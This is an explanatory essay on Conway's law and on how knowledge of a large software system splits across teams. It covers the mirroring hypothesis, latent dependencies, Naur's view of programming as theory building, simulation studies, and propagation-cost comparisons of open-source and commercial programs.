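# Conway's law and the fragmentation of system understanding across teams

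## What Conway's law claims

Conway's law is the claim that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structure. The computer scientist Melvin Conway, in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), meant it for designs of every kind, from laws to weapons, but software engineers cite it most. A large program is built by many teams, and each knows its own part best. If the program is divided the way the teams are, knowledge of it probably is too. It may then be unclear who understands what the parts do together, a problem that doesn't arise when one person writes a small program. This problem also matters for proposals to build advanced AI as many separate services instead of one agent.

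### The argument of 1968

Conway defined design broadly, as making a whole out of diverse parts. His definition covers programming a computer and also explaining an airplane crash, where investigators have to fit separate accounts of the flight path, the radio traffic and the damage into one story. The early decisions in all such work are mostly about how to organize it. Someone has to set the boundaries of the job and form a rough idea of how the system will divide before a manager can set up groups and assign tasks. The groups coordinate as they work, and at the end someone consolidates their subdesigns into one design.

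People form the rough idea of the design when they know least about the problem, and it is hard to undo. Once a manager has split the work, the teams can't pursue designs that need close cooperation between groups with no channel between them. Each further delegation narrows the range of possible designs again. Conway concluded that no design group is "both organized and unbiased".

The core of the argument compares two drawings. One shows the system, with a dot for each part and a line between any two parts that interact. Each line stands for an interface, the agreed way in which two parts of a system interact. The other drawing shows the organization, with a dot for each design group and a line between groups that communicate. Conway then reasons from the system to the organization:

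1. Some group designed each part, so every dot in the system has a matching dot in the organization.
2. Where two parts interact, their designers must have agreed on an interface. So the two groups have a line between them, unless one group designed both parts.
3. Where two parts do not interact, their designers had nothing to negotiate, so there is no line between the groups.

Conway rightly put the word "proof" in quotation marks. Step 2 is fairly strong, because two parts are unlikely to work together if nobody has settled what passes between them, although a programmer can also read another team's documentation without ever speaking to its author. Step 3 is weaker, because two groups can talk every day while their programs exchange nothing. Conway saw part of the difficulty and acknowledged in a note to the paper that the claim "may be trivial", depending on what meaningful negotiation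 means. If negotiation is whatever produced the interface, the law is true by definition. The same note also gives a more substantive reading, which is that one group will almost never compromise its design to suit another unless it absolutely must.

Even if all three steps hold, they establish a match but not its cause. To explain the cause, Conway needs two more premises, that many different designs would do any given job and that organizations cannot freely change who talks to whom. An organization will then tend to pick a design that fits its existing communication channels. Conway expected this effect to be stronger in larger organizations because they are less flexible. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, allow for influence in either direction or both at once, since a firm may also rearrange its people to suit a technology.

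### Homomorphism and isomorphism

Suppose an online shop consists of four programs: a catalogue, a basket, a payment program and a delivery program. The catalogue passes prices to the basket, the basket sends orders to the payment program, and the payment program books a van through the delivery program. Team A is responsible for the catalogue and the basket, team B for payment, and team C for delivery.

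The drawing of the system has four dots and three lines. The drawing of the organization has three dots and two lines, from A to B and from B to C, because team A has both the catalogue and the basket, and the line between them is now inside the team. Conway called this a collapsed version of the system's structure. He called the relation a homomorphism, a mathematical term for a mapping that preserves structure but may send several things to one. Here the mapping goes from parts to teams, so a team may have several parts but each part has only one team.

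An isomorphism is stricter because it pairs the dots one to one. In *Structured Design*, an early textbook on dividing programs into parts, Yourdon and Constantine (1978) first give a mild version of the law, in which a system "reflects" the organization behind it, and then a stronger version, in which the two are isomorphic. De Pauw (2026) points out in *Beyond the Shades of Conway's Law* that under the stronger version, no team could be responsible for more than one service. Team A breaks that rule, as does any team that looks after two programs, so the stronger version is false as a general law.

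Conway's weaker version of the law is enough to support Yourdon and Constantine's main consequence, that design teams that do not communicate will build subsystems that do not communicate or share facilities. Yourdon and Constantine expected duplicated work as a result, because teams that design separately miss the chance to write a common piece once.

The shop can also behave in ways that no team notices. Teams A and C never talk, because their programs exchange nothing. If the basket sends an order up to three times when payment doesn't respond, and payment tries delivery up to three times for each of those, one customer click can produce nine requests to delivery when delivery is slow. Team C's workload therefore depends on a number that team A chose, even though every program is doing what its team intended. The extra requests are an example of system-level behavior, which arises from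 several components together and cannot be seen in any one of them.

### Why large designs disintegrate

The second half of Conway's paper gets less attention than the law, though Colyer much prefers it in *How Do Committees Invent? and Ironies of Automation*. There Conway explains why the structures of large systems tend to fall apart during development. The first designers realize that the system will be large, and pressure from above leads them to put too many people on it. Ordinary management of so large a group then breaks up its communication. Because of the homomorphism between the organization and the system, the system's structure becomes fragmented too.

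Among $n$ people there are $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, which makes 28 pairs for eight people and 4,950 for a hundred. Nobody could keep up all those contacts and still work, so managers restrict them, typically by giving each person one superior and at most about seven subordinates. A hundred people in such a hierarchy have 99 lines of command, or 2% of the possible pairs. People also talk outside the chain of command, so 2% is a lower bound on contact. But the more closely protocol holds them to those lines, the more their systems should resemble the organization chart. Conway thought that military-style organizations produced such systems.

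Conway argued that the initial designer is tempted to delegate when the system's complexity "approaches his limits of comprehension". The designer then either simplifies the system until it is comprehensible again or loses control of it. Deadlines add pressure to delegate, because a manager who misses the schedule with resources left unused can be accused of mismanagement. A designer who would rather keep working on the problem therefore has to split it up.

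This remark bears more directly than the law itself on who understands the parts together. If Conway is right, managers often divide a project because nobody understands all of it. Whole-system understanding (the ability to explain and predict system-level behavior) may therefore be missing from the start, rather than lost when the work is divided.

Conway offered little support for these claims beyond a general appeal to the large military information systems of the previous dozen years. Yourdon and Constantine add one case, which they heard from the consultant George Mealy. IBM had about 50 technical people working on its operating system OS/360 when a projection showed that the work would take twice as long as it should. Management doubled the staff four times, and nearly a fifth time, and the project did worse than the projection for the original 50. This is good evidence that adding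 people can fail, but it doesn't show that broken communication was the reason.

### The missing proof

Harvard Business Review rejected the paper in 1967 because, as Conway recalls, he had not proved his thesis. He has since attributed the rejection more to differing notions of proof than to the paper itself. The computing magazine *Datamation* published the paper in April 1968. According to Yourdon and Constantine, participants at a symposium on modular programming coined the name "Conway's law" that same year. Fred Brooks later popularized the name in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on software projects.

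Conway's most concrete example does not prove his law. Eight people had to write compilers, programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions, for the languages COBOL and ALGOL. Five people worked on the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three worked on the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three. But the managers had assigned people after estimating how hard each job was, so the harder job may simply have needed more people and more phases. O'Reilly's *Conway's Law*, a chapter of the collection *Making Software*, acknowledges that there was little empirical evidence for the law at the time.

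The case for the law therefore has to come from later work, which needed a claim that could be proved false. Researchers use the mirroring hypothesis, which predicts organizational ties wherever there are technical dependencies. An organizational tie is a link that helps people coordinate, such as regular communication, a shared site or a shared employer. A technical dependency exists when a change to one component may require a change to another. Ties and dependencies can be observed separately, which avoids the risk of circularity in Conway's note, and Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 empirical studies of the hypothesis. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a test of whether delegation to AI agents also shapes software, beyond the effect of human communication, so the list of relevant ties may grow.

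### Modules and services

A module is a part of a system that people can work on largely without knowing the internals of the other parts. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, called it "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", so the word already refers to people as well as code. *Architectures, Coordination, and Distance* (1999), a paper from Bell Labs, takes that phrase to mean that technical design and organizational design are inseparable.

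Parnas hoped that good modules would let people study a system one module at a time, and compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program. In one, each module was a step in the processing, and the steps shared tables in memory. Changing how the program stored its lines of text therefore meant changing every module, and Parnas judged that the program would "only be comprehensible as a whole". In the other, each module hid one design decision from the rest, and the same change affected only one module. Parnas acknowledged that the judgment about comprehensibility was subjective, and the program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two. The comparison still shows that dividing a system need not destroy understanding of it, and that much depends on where the divisions are made.

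Many firms now build software as a service architecture, which consists of many separately run programs that call one another over a network. When the programs are small, engineers call them microservices. The standard description, James Lewis and Martin Fowler's article *Microservices* (2014), contrasts services with libraries, which are components linked into one program. A team can release a new version of its service without releasing the whole application again, and network calls force the team to make the service's interface explicit.

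Lewis and Fowler also use Conway's law as advice. When a firm has separate teams for screens, server programs and databases, even a simple change can become a cross-team project, and a team in a hurry puts the new logic into whichever program it has access to. They recommend building a separate service for each business function and giving it a team with all the necessary skills. This is easiest at the start of a project, because moving a responsibility between services is harder than moving it within a program. In *Conway's Law Doesn't Apply to Rigid Designs* (2022), the consultant Mathias Verraes accepts the law for new or flexible systems but argues that reorganizing teams will not reshape a rigid one. A client's technology chief had told him that the company reorganized but the system did not change to match.

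Even an explicit interface leaves out some dependencies. The interface between basket and payment would normally specify the format of an order, but it need not specify how many times payment tries to reach delivery. Without that number, team A could not tell from the interface that a fourth attempt by the basket raises the worst case from nine requests to twelve. A latent dependency is a real dependency that no interface records and no team has noticed.

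### Kinds of ownership, grades of understanding

In a software firm, owning a service can mean being responsible for writing its code or for running it, including getting up at night when it fails. *Code Ownership* (2024) describes the first kind of ownership as a chain of responsibility that ties specific parts of the code to developers or teams, and it also indicates who knows those parts best. Traditionally, developers handed finished software to a separate operations department. Amazon combined the two jobs. In a 2006 interview with ACM Queue, its technology chief, Werner Vogels, gave the motto "You build it, you run it" and said that one team designs, builds and operates each service.

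Giving each program an owner does not make anyone responsible for the behavior of the whole system. In the shop, all four programs have an owner in both of Amazon's senses, yet nobody is responsible for the nine requests. Team C will get the alarm but can only treat the symptom, because the retry settings belong to Teams A and B.

Ownership can fail even for a single component. *The Technical Debt Gamble* (2025), a case study of a large industrial microservice system, reports that developers could say too little about three of the services they were asked about, because they regarded those services as the other team's. The lead architect warned of "orphaned microservices", which each team believes to be the other's responsibility. A microservice has a name and a place in the code, so a manager who notices that it has no owner can assign it to somebody. An interaction between services often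 has neither until it causes trouble. Research has not helped much with this problem, because earlier studies each examined a single target of ownership and defined the term to suit it, according to *A Mosaic of Perspectives* (2025).

Understanding also comes in levels, and evidence about one level is easily mistaken for evidence about another. The lowest level is knowing whom to ask. Explaining a behavior is harder. After the bad day, an engineer with records from all the programs could trace the nine requests back to one click. Predicting a behavior is harder still, because somebody would have to know what a change to team A's retry setting will do to delivery before the team makes it. A firm can therefore be good at explaining its failures afterwards without being able to predict new ones.

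In a big system, even knowing whom to ask is hard. *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, by Parnas, Clements and Weiss, describes a rebuild of the flight software for the A-7E, a military aircraft. Earlier attempts to hide design decisions inside modules had involved 5 to 20 modules, but this one would need hundreds. The engineers saw that hiding "could backfire", because most maintainers would know nothing about the insides of most modules and would have to search piles of documents to find which modules a change affected. They therefore wrote a guide, arranged as a tree, that listed which module hid which decision. Such a guide would lead an engineer at the shop straight to the retry settings in the basket and in payment. It would not show that the two settings multiply, because that is not a decision any module hides, so the engineer would already have to know to look for it.

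## Theory: why structure follows communication and why knowledge divides with it

Conway's drawings of dots and lines work for a handful of programs. For anything larger, researchers put the same information into two matrices and compare them cell by cell. Colfer and Baldwin explain the method with an example in which Alice does Task 1, Bob does Task 2 and Carol does Task 3. Task 2 depends on Task 1, so a change in Alice's work may force a change in Bob's. There are no other dependencies.

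The technical dependency matrix has a row and a column for each task, and its only mark is in Bob's row and Alice's column. The organizational ties matrix has the same rows and columns, but a mark there stands for a tie between two people. The mirroring hypothesis predicts that the two matrices will have entries in the same cells. Here they are laid over each other, with D for the dependency and T for the predicted tie:

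| | Task 1 (Alice) | Task 2 (Bob) | Task 3 (Carol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task 1 (Alice)** | – | | |
| **Task 2 (Bob)** | D, T | – | |
| **Task 3 (Carol)** | | | – |

Carol's work has nothing to do with the others', so the hypothesis predicts no ties for her. In real projects, it predicts only that ties will tend to be more common where dependencies are denser.

The matrices can disagree in two ways. If Bob relies on Alice but they never talk, there is a D without a T, which Songhori and Nasiry (2020), in *Organizational Structure, Subsystem Interaction Pattern, and Misalignments in Complex NPD Projects*, call a hidden dependency. If Alice and Carol meet every week but their work doesn't depend on each other's, there is a T without a D, or spurious communication. Bob may know that he relies on Alice and still never call her, so a missing tie is not necessarily a latent dependency.

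Communication ties are hard to measure because conversations leave few traces. Researchers often use a shared site or employer as a proxy, although people in the same building can ignore each other for years. Colfer and Baldwin limit the dependencies that matter to cases where one person has to predict what another will do in order to choose well. A lack of knowledge does the most harm in these cases.

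### Thompson against Conway

A match between the matrices doesn't show which one came first. The organization theorist James Thompson and Conway arrived at the hypothesis at about the same time, Thompson by arguing that an organization's structure follows from its technology, and Conway by arguing that a system's design follows from the organization that builds it. Colfer and Baldwin found no evidence that either knew of the other.

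In 1967, Thompson argued that because people can only think through so much, those with interdependent tasks should sit together and talk more to each other than to outsiders. When there is too much interdependence for that, the organization should rank the dependencies, group the people with the strongest ones, and combine these small groups into "an overarching second-order group". Thompson also assumed that conflict becomes more likely in proportion to interdependence. The resulting hierarchy therefore gives people a way to settle disputes as well as talk.

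In Conway's account, the groups come first and the design follows. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) explain in *Exploring the Duality Between Product and Organizational Architectures* that this could happen because a firm's governance, routines and communication patterns limit where it looks for solutions.

Colfer and Baldwin suspect that professional habit explains part of the disagreement. Management scholars tend to treat technical dependencies as fixed and the organization as something to design, while engineers tend to do the reverse. A firm can change either with some effort.

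Timing alone cannot reliably show whether communication shaped the design, as in Conway's account, or the design shaped communication, as in Thompson's. Suppose Bob and Carol move into one office in January and their tasks become interdependent in June. The move may have led to the dependency, but a manager who already planned to join their programs may have seated them together for that reason. A better test of Conway's account is to check whether the design changes after a reorganization unrelated to the software, such as an office closure. Testing Thompson's account requires a technical change imposed from outside. For example, if a new law forced two independent programs to exchange data, researchers could check whether their teams then began to talk.

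Even these tests would have to rule out the influence of people who affect both the organization and the product architecture. *A third dimension in the mirror?* suggests that chief executives' characteristics may affect both the choice of architecture and how closely the organization matches it.

De Pauw thinks that teams shape a new system, but that as its parts become more tightly coupled, the system increasingly limits how the firm can arrange its teams. The "inverse Conway maneuver", which Jonny LeRoy and Matt Simons of the consultancy ThoughtWorks named in 2010, is the popular advice that firms should reorganize their teams first to get the architecture they want. De Pauw therefore expects it to fail for old, rigid systems, as does Verraes.

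There is a little evidence on the order of events. *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems* (Gosme, 2025) examined the histories of 50 large open-source projects, using a statistical test of whether the past of one series helps to predict another. Early in a project, developers' activity mostly predicted how well the code's structure persisted. In mature projects, the prediction ran almost equally both ways, and the ratio between the two directions rose from about 0.7 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect balance. This resembles de Pauw's account, but the study measured how much developers do, not who talks to whom. The result also held when the boundary between early and mature was set at 20%, 33% or 50%, but it weakened or reversed at 25% and 40%, so it is weak support for either direction.

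### Mirroring as a saving of attention

Whichever side moves first, Colfer and Baldwin explain the match in the same way: attention is scarce, and mirroring saves it. The formula for pairs of people, $n(n-1)/2$, also counts the possible links between teams. Cipriani (2023), in *Communication is a sign of dysfunction*, credits the formula to Brooks's book of 1975, although Conway had already put the number at roughly half the square of the headcount. It gives:

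- $5 \times 4 / 2 = 10$ links for five teams
- $50 \times 49 / 2 = 1{,}225$ links for fifty teams

Suppose every pair of teams needed half an hour a week to keep up with each other. With five teams, each would spend two hours a week on this. With fifty, each would spend 24.5 hours, well over half the working week. If each of the fifty teams instead depended on four others and talked only to those, there would be 100 links rather than 1,225, and each team would again spend two hours. That time would vary with the team's number of dependencies, not with the size of the firm.

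Nobody has to plan this. People form ties where problems keep coming up and let the other ties lapse, so the pattern of their contacts gradually comes to resemble the system's dependencies. The explanation also implies that a simple system doesn't need mirroring, because everyone can understand it.

Attention may not fully explain mirroring. Nickerson and Zenger, whose 2004 theory Colfer and Baldwin discuss, point to opportunism. People who share knowledge risk having it stolen, and others may hoard what they know. A common employer reduces both problems. If they are right, easier communication alone won't free firms from mirroring, because it doesn't stop a partner from keeping secrets.

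### How hiding creates latent dependencies

Saving this time also limits what people know about the system, because they learn much of what they know from the colleagues they deal with. Henderson and Clark (1990), whom Colfer and Baldwin quote, argued that an organization's knowledge comes to mirror the internal structure of its product. Hiding design decisions inside modules, as Parnas recommended, encourages this mirroring.

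If every team knows the inside of its own module but only the interfaces of neighboring modules, no team has all the facts behind a dependency that the interfaces leave out. Those facts lie inside at least two modules. The firm as a whole has them, but nobody has a reason to combine them, because the teams involved may have no contact and the firm, to save effort, doesn't have them meet. A latent dependency can therefore go unknown even when every team is competent.

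A researcher who fills in the dependency matrix from the documented interfaces can also miss a latent dependency, so a firm with a serious one may look perfectly mirrored.

Colfer and Baldwin therefore insist that designers first find the dependencies and their causes. Designers can then remove some of the dependencies through common design rules, and hiding the inside of each part is safe only after that. A firm that divides its system too early misses dependencies, and the whole system may fail as a result. Even a careful map of dependencies goes out of date, since next month's change may add a new one.

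The argument assumes that knowledge divides as strictly as tasks do, which is not always the case. Brusoni and colleagues (2001), a study which Colfer and Baldwin also draw on, looked at complex products built by many firms and found that the firms that put the parts together "know more than they make", with expertise far beyond the work they did themselves. Colfer and Baldwin call this partial mirroring, in which tasks follow the modules but some people's knowledge deliberately extends beyond their tasks. These are the people who might spot a latent dependency, if their knowledge covers the internals of the modules involved.

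### Five services in a row

A chain of stores runs five services, each with its own team, and each service passes one number to the next. The Sales service reports how many units of a product the stores sold each day. It has always subtracted returns, but the interface specifies only a whole number called "units sold". One day the Sales team stops subtracting returns. For a product with 680 sales and 60 returns a day, the reported number rises from 620 to 680.

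| Service | Rule inside the service | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | reports units sold per day | 620 | 680 |
| Forecasting | multiplies by three, for the next three days | 1,860 | 2,040 |
| Stock | adds a reserve of 100 units | 1,960 | 2,140 |
| Purchasing | rounds up to full pallets of 100 units | 20 | 22 |
| Transport | books trucks that hold 20 pallets each | 1 | 2 |

A rise of about 10% at one end of the system has doubled the number of trucks at the other. Every number is in the right format, and every service follows its own rule. The Forecasting team thinks the new figure reflects a good week.

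Each team knows its own rule and what its direct neighbors promise. Transport, for instance, promises Purchasing that it will collect any number of pallets the next morning. Even if Sales had told everybody about the change in advance, the first four teams could not have worked out that a second truck would be needed, because they don't know how many pallets fit on a truck. If a truck held 25, then 22 pallets would fit on one, yet everything these four teams know would be the same.

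The Transport team does know the capacity, but not that Forecasting looks three days ahead. If Forecasting looked only two days ahead, the new sales figure would lead to 15 pallets and one truck, so Transport can't work it out either. In practice, Sales wouldn't even tell them the new figure. Five teams make ten pairs, and only the four neighboring pairs share an interface. Sales and Transport are one of the other six, so in a mirrored organization they have no tie.

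Running all five services together before the release would help only if the tester chose the right product. For a product with net sales of 500 and gross sales of 550, the order would rise from 16 pallets to 18, but one truck would still be enough, so the tester would see nothing wrong with the trucks.

The example is deliberately awkward, and it shows only that good local knowledge can be insufficient. The teams could easily have avoided this problem. If the interface had specified "after returns", the Sales team would have known that it was breaking a promise. One person who had read all five rules could also do the sum in a minute, but this would be much harder with hundreds of services whose rules change every week.

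### Naur's theory of programs

Reading the rules may not be enough, even for somebody with unlimited time. Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. Naur called this knowledge a theory in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, meaning that somebody who has it can do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to change it when the world changes.

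Naur's main evidence is a story about two groups. Group A had written a good compiler, which group B wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. Group B received the full program text, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, although the documentation discussed at length the facilities they should have used. Group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made that structure useless.

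In another of Naur's cases, programmers who had worked for years on a system of about 200,000 lines diagnosed its faults almost entirely from memory and the annotated program text. They could not think of any further documentation that would help. Customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance but still regularly had trouble.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, and that nobody can revive it from documents alone. Two cases from personal experience or from colleagues cannot prove that revival is impossible, but they are decent evidence that capable people with complete documents can miss what the original team sees at once.

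Naur was mostly writing about one program and one team. In a large system, each team can have the theory of its own program while nobody has a theory of the whole. Naur came closest to this point when he criticized a study of changes to a commercial system with 500 programmers for not showing how the design decisions were distributed among them. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) extends Naur's idea to teams and says they need a "shared living theory". If Naur is right, a firm can't restore understanding of the whole system just by publishing the inside of every module.

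Some recent writers think Naur was wrong about documents. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that AI coding agents remember nothing from one session to the next, so a program's theory has to be stored outside anyone's mind, mainly in the code, where people can inspect and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) holds that well-written natural language can convey the theory too. The stores' five services support both sides. The code contains everything needed to predict the second truck, but not the reason a forecast should leave out returned goods. Without that reason, a reader can't tell whether the second truck is a mistake or a correction.

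### Simulated teams and abstract maps

If dividing knowledge saves attention but hides dependencies, there should be conditions under which strict mirroring stops paying. Several researchers have looked for them with the NK model, a simulation in which a design has $N$ components, each with a choice of versions. The contribution of a component depends on its own version and on the versions of $K$ others. The score of a whole design $x$ is the average contribution:

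$$F(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x_i;\, x_{i_1}, \dots, x_{i_K})$$

The computer draws the values of $f_i$ at random. If $K = 0$, teams that improve each component separately will reach the best design. As $K$ grows, a change that helps one component often harms others, and teams get stuck on designs that no small change can improve.

In *Grounding the "mirroring hypothesis"*, Querbes and Frenken (2018) used this model to compare organizations with different degrees of mirroring. Exact mirroring worked well only for products with many components and low complexity. Imperfect mirroring did better for products with few components and high complexity. This is plausible because when nearly every component depends on every other, any strict division cuts through important dependencies.

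Hahn, Zhou and colleagues (2025) simulated software teams in *Organizing for Software Product Development* and found that frequent coordination between teams could substitute for mirroring. According to a summary from their university, NUS Computing's *Designing better software teams*, mirroring helped less as complexity rose, and moderate coordination often worked better than very little or a great deal. The summary also recommends fewer teams with broader responsibilities where coordination takes a lot of effort, since more of the dependencies then fall inside a team.

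In Songhori and Nasiry's simulations, when the design was modular, a project with a hidden dependency took longer than a fully aligned one but ended up with a better design. Teams that couldn't see the dependency wrongly rejected some good designs, and these errors made them explore more widely. This is a real objection to treating every hidden dependency as a loss. But the simulations measured only the quality of the design and the time it took to settle. They didn't count outages, which the same ignorance can cause in a running service.

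Matsutani, Ohmori and colleagues (2024), in *Conway's Law, Revised from a Mathematical Viewpoint*, take a different approach and tidy up Conway's mathematics. They put a graph of tasks between the system and the organization. A map $p$ first sends each module to a task, and a map $i$ then sends each task to its own team:

$$G_S \xrightarrow{\;p\;} G_T \xrightarrow{\;i\;} G_O$$

The same system and organization may allow several such task graphs. Matsutani and colleagues recommend a simple one because a complicated one requires more communication, and they suggest that management consists of choosing among the maps.

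Matsutani and colleagues also found a flaw in Conway's wording. In the usual definition of a homomorphism between simple graphs, two linked modules can't belong to the same team, because the team would need a link to itself. The online shop breaks this rule, since team A has both the catalogue and the basket. They therefore use a weaker kind of map that allows links inside a team. Under this map, a single person can build a system of any structure, and so can an organization in which everyone talks to everyone, if it is large enough and attention is unlimited. The revised law therefore restricts a design only where communication is restricted. Where a desired system doesn't fit the organization, they expect the organization to build a version with some of the connections missing.

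Matsutani and colleagues present their mathematics without data and leave open what the lines should mean in practice. A line between teams could stand for communication, shared knowledge or responsibility, and the law might hold for only some of these. The simulations also can't show whether Thompson or Conway was right, because the researcher sets both the dependencies and the teams. They can show that a mechanism would work under the stated assumptions, but not how often it operates in real firms. Researchers know about the hidden dependencies they put into a simulation, whereas a real firm has no list of its latent dependencies to count.

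## Comparisons across products, firms and industries

Researchers can test Conway's law on real products, which they cannot do with simulations. The most useful test compares products of the same kind built by very different organizations. If Conway was right, each product should resemble the organization that made it, whereas if function determines structure, the products should have similar internal structures. MacCormack and colleagues made this comparison with software because a tool can extract dependencies from source code, which is impossible for a physical product.

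### Volunteers and firms

MacCormack and colleagues paired programs written by open-source communities with programs of the same type written by small, close-knit teams, mostly in firms. Anyone may read, copy and change an open-source program's code, and volunteers write much of it in large projects. The finance program GnuCash, for example, has 138 credited contributors, whose email addresses point to 76 organizations and 27 countries.

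Organization theorists call such a group loosely coupled. Its members have different goals, come and go as they like, take orders from nobody and mostly never meet. A tightly coupled organization has a common goal, a fixed staff and managers who can settle disputes. One such organization, a "handful" of programmers at a single site, wrote the commercial finance program MyBooks.

The prediction was that loosely coupled organizations would write more modular programs. In a shared office, a programmer who wants a faster program can ask a colleague how another module works and write code that relies on the answer, which makes one module depend on the other. Volunteers who never meet have fewer chances to do this.

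### How far a change can reach

MacCormack and colleagues compared the programs by propagation cost, the average share of a system's components that a change to one component could affect, directly or indirectly. They treated each source file, a text file of program code, as a component. If a function in file A calls a function in file B, A depends on B, because a change to B may affect A.

Their worked example has six components. A calls B and C, B calls D, C calls E, and E calls F. Let $M$ be a matrix with a 1 for each of these five calls, in the row of the caller and the column of the component it calls. Then $M^2$ shows the paths of two calls, such as A to C to E, and $M^3$ shows the only path of three, from A to F. There are no longer paths. Adding these matrices together, and counting each component as dependent on itself, gives the visibility matrix $V$, in which any cell with at least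 one path gets a 1:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **F** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The propagation cost is the share of cells that contain a 1:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} V_{ij} = \frac{15}{36} \approx 41.7\%$$

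Six of the 15 filled cells are on the diagonal and five are direct calls. The other four are indirect dependencies, which a programmer can find only by following a chain of calls.

Adding a single call from F to A would create a loop of A, C, E and F, each of which would then depend on all six components. The number of filled cells would rise from 15 to 27, and the propagation cost from 41.7% to 75%.

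The measure shows where a change could reach, but not whether it would do harm there. The chain of stores with five services in a row would score 60% (15 of 25 cells) whether a truck held 20 pallets or 25, but the new sales figure would lead to a second booking only if the truck held 20.

### The results

In every pair, the program from the loosely coupled organization had the lower propagation cost. The operating system Linux appears in two pairs. Its natural rival, Solaris, is much larger, so MacCormack and colleagues also compared Linux with XNU, the central part of Apple's operating system.

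| Type of program | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GnuCash, 7.74% | MyBooks, 47.14% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.25% | StarWriter, 41.77% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.62% | StarCalc, 54.31% | 2.3 |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.18% | Solaris, 22.59% | 3.1 |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.21% | XNU, 24.83% | 3.4 |
| Database | MySQL, 11.30% | Berkeley DB, 43.23% | 3.8 |

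The paper's abstract reports a difference of up to a factor of eight, but the largest ratio within a pair is about six. A ratio near eight appears only between programs of different types, such as StarCalc and Linux. Even the smaller ratios are large in practice. On average, a change to one Solaris file could reach more than 2,400 others.

The programs differed mainly in how direct calls between files linked up into chains and loops. The number of direct calls doesn't explain the gap. Relative to the number of possible pairs of files, Gnumeric had slightly more calls than StarCalc, and Linux and Solaris were about equal.

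People find these chains hard to see. MacCormack and colleagues report that the commercial managers they work with "almost always think their designs are highly modular". In *Hidden Structure*, Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014) examined 1,286 releases of 17 applications and identified each release's core, the largest group of files that depend on one another in a loop. Neither the number of files nor the average number of dependencies per file reliably predicted whether a program had a large core. The folder structure didn't reveal the core either. In one version of Linux, 118 of the 2,419 files were in the core, and they were spread across eight of the ten main folders. A team responsible for one folder could therefore know it thoroughly and still be surprised by the effects of a change.

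Baldwin and colleagues also compared the pairs by the size of the core. The open-source program had the smaller core in every pair. In the finance pair, the core held 3.4% of the open-source program's files and 69.6% of the other program's. This confirms that the finding doesn't depend on one formula, but it isn't a second test of Conway's law because the programs are the same.

### Doubts about the pairs

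The study covers only five types of program. If organization made no difference, the open-source program would be the more modular one in all five comparisons by chance one time in 32, or about 3%. MacCormack and colleagues also report much smaller probabilities for the individual pairs, but these are too small because their test treats each file as a separate observation, when one change can affect many files. In the six-component example, one new call changed how many components C, E and F depended on, and a single loop in a real program can do the same to hundreds of files.

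Firms rarely let outsiders see their code, so most programs on the commercial side are stand-ins with published source code. Of the six tightly coupled programs, only MyBooks had never had its source code published. The StarWriter and StarCalc versions are the first that their owner released under an open license. Berkeley DB had an open license from early on, but a handful of people who worked closely together wrote it. XNU is an awkward case because Baldwin and colleagues list its origin as open source but also use it as the closed program in a pair. These substitutions are mostly reasonable because the hypothesis concerns who wrote the code, regardless of who may read it.

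The age of the programs is another problem. The version of MyBooks dates from the early 1990s, before the GnuCash project started in 1997, so GnuCash's developers could have learned from a decade of other finance programs. The comparison of Linux with Solaris is better in this respect, because both appeared in the early 1990s and drew on Unix. Solaris had about twice as many files, but larger programs tend to have the same or a lower propagation cost, so its size should, if anything, have lowered its propagation cost.

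Function calls are also only one kind of dependency. Two files that read the same stored data can affect each other without any call between them. This limits what the method can show about a service architecture, where programs call one another over a network. If each of the six components became a separate service, a tool that follows only function calls would find only the diagonal, and the propagation cost would fall to 16.7%, even though the services would still depend on one another as before.

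The most serious doubt is whether open-source communities make programs modular or modular programs attract communities. Volunteers can choose among many projects, and if they prefer programs they can understand one part at a time, only modular ones will attract many contributors. MacCormack and colleagues included only successful projects with at least 300 source files, so they would then have found modular programs even if no community had ever changed a design. They raise this possibility themselves and think that selection and the community's gradual influence on the design probably work together.

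The spreadsheet Gnumeric shows how hard it is to separate a team's effect on a program's design from the design's effect on the team. Gnumeric had by far the highest propagation cost of the open-source programs, and one person had made almost 40% of its changes and four people about 70%. In the web server Apache, which had a propagation cost below 1%, the top four made less than 25%. MacCormack and colleagues took this as support for mirroring, because fewer people had made most of the changes in the more tightly coupled program. But Gnumeric had over 50 contributors at its peak and later only 10 to 15, and they note that its tangled design may have been a major reason for the decline.

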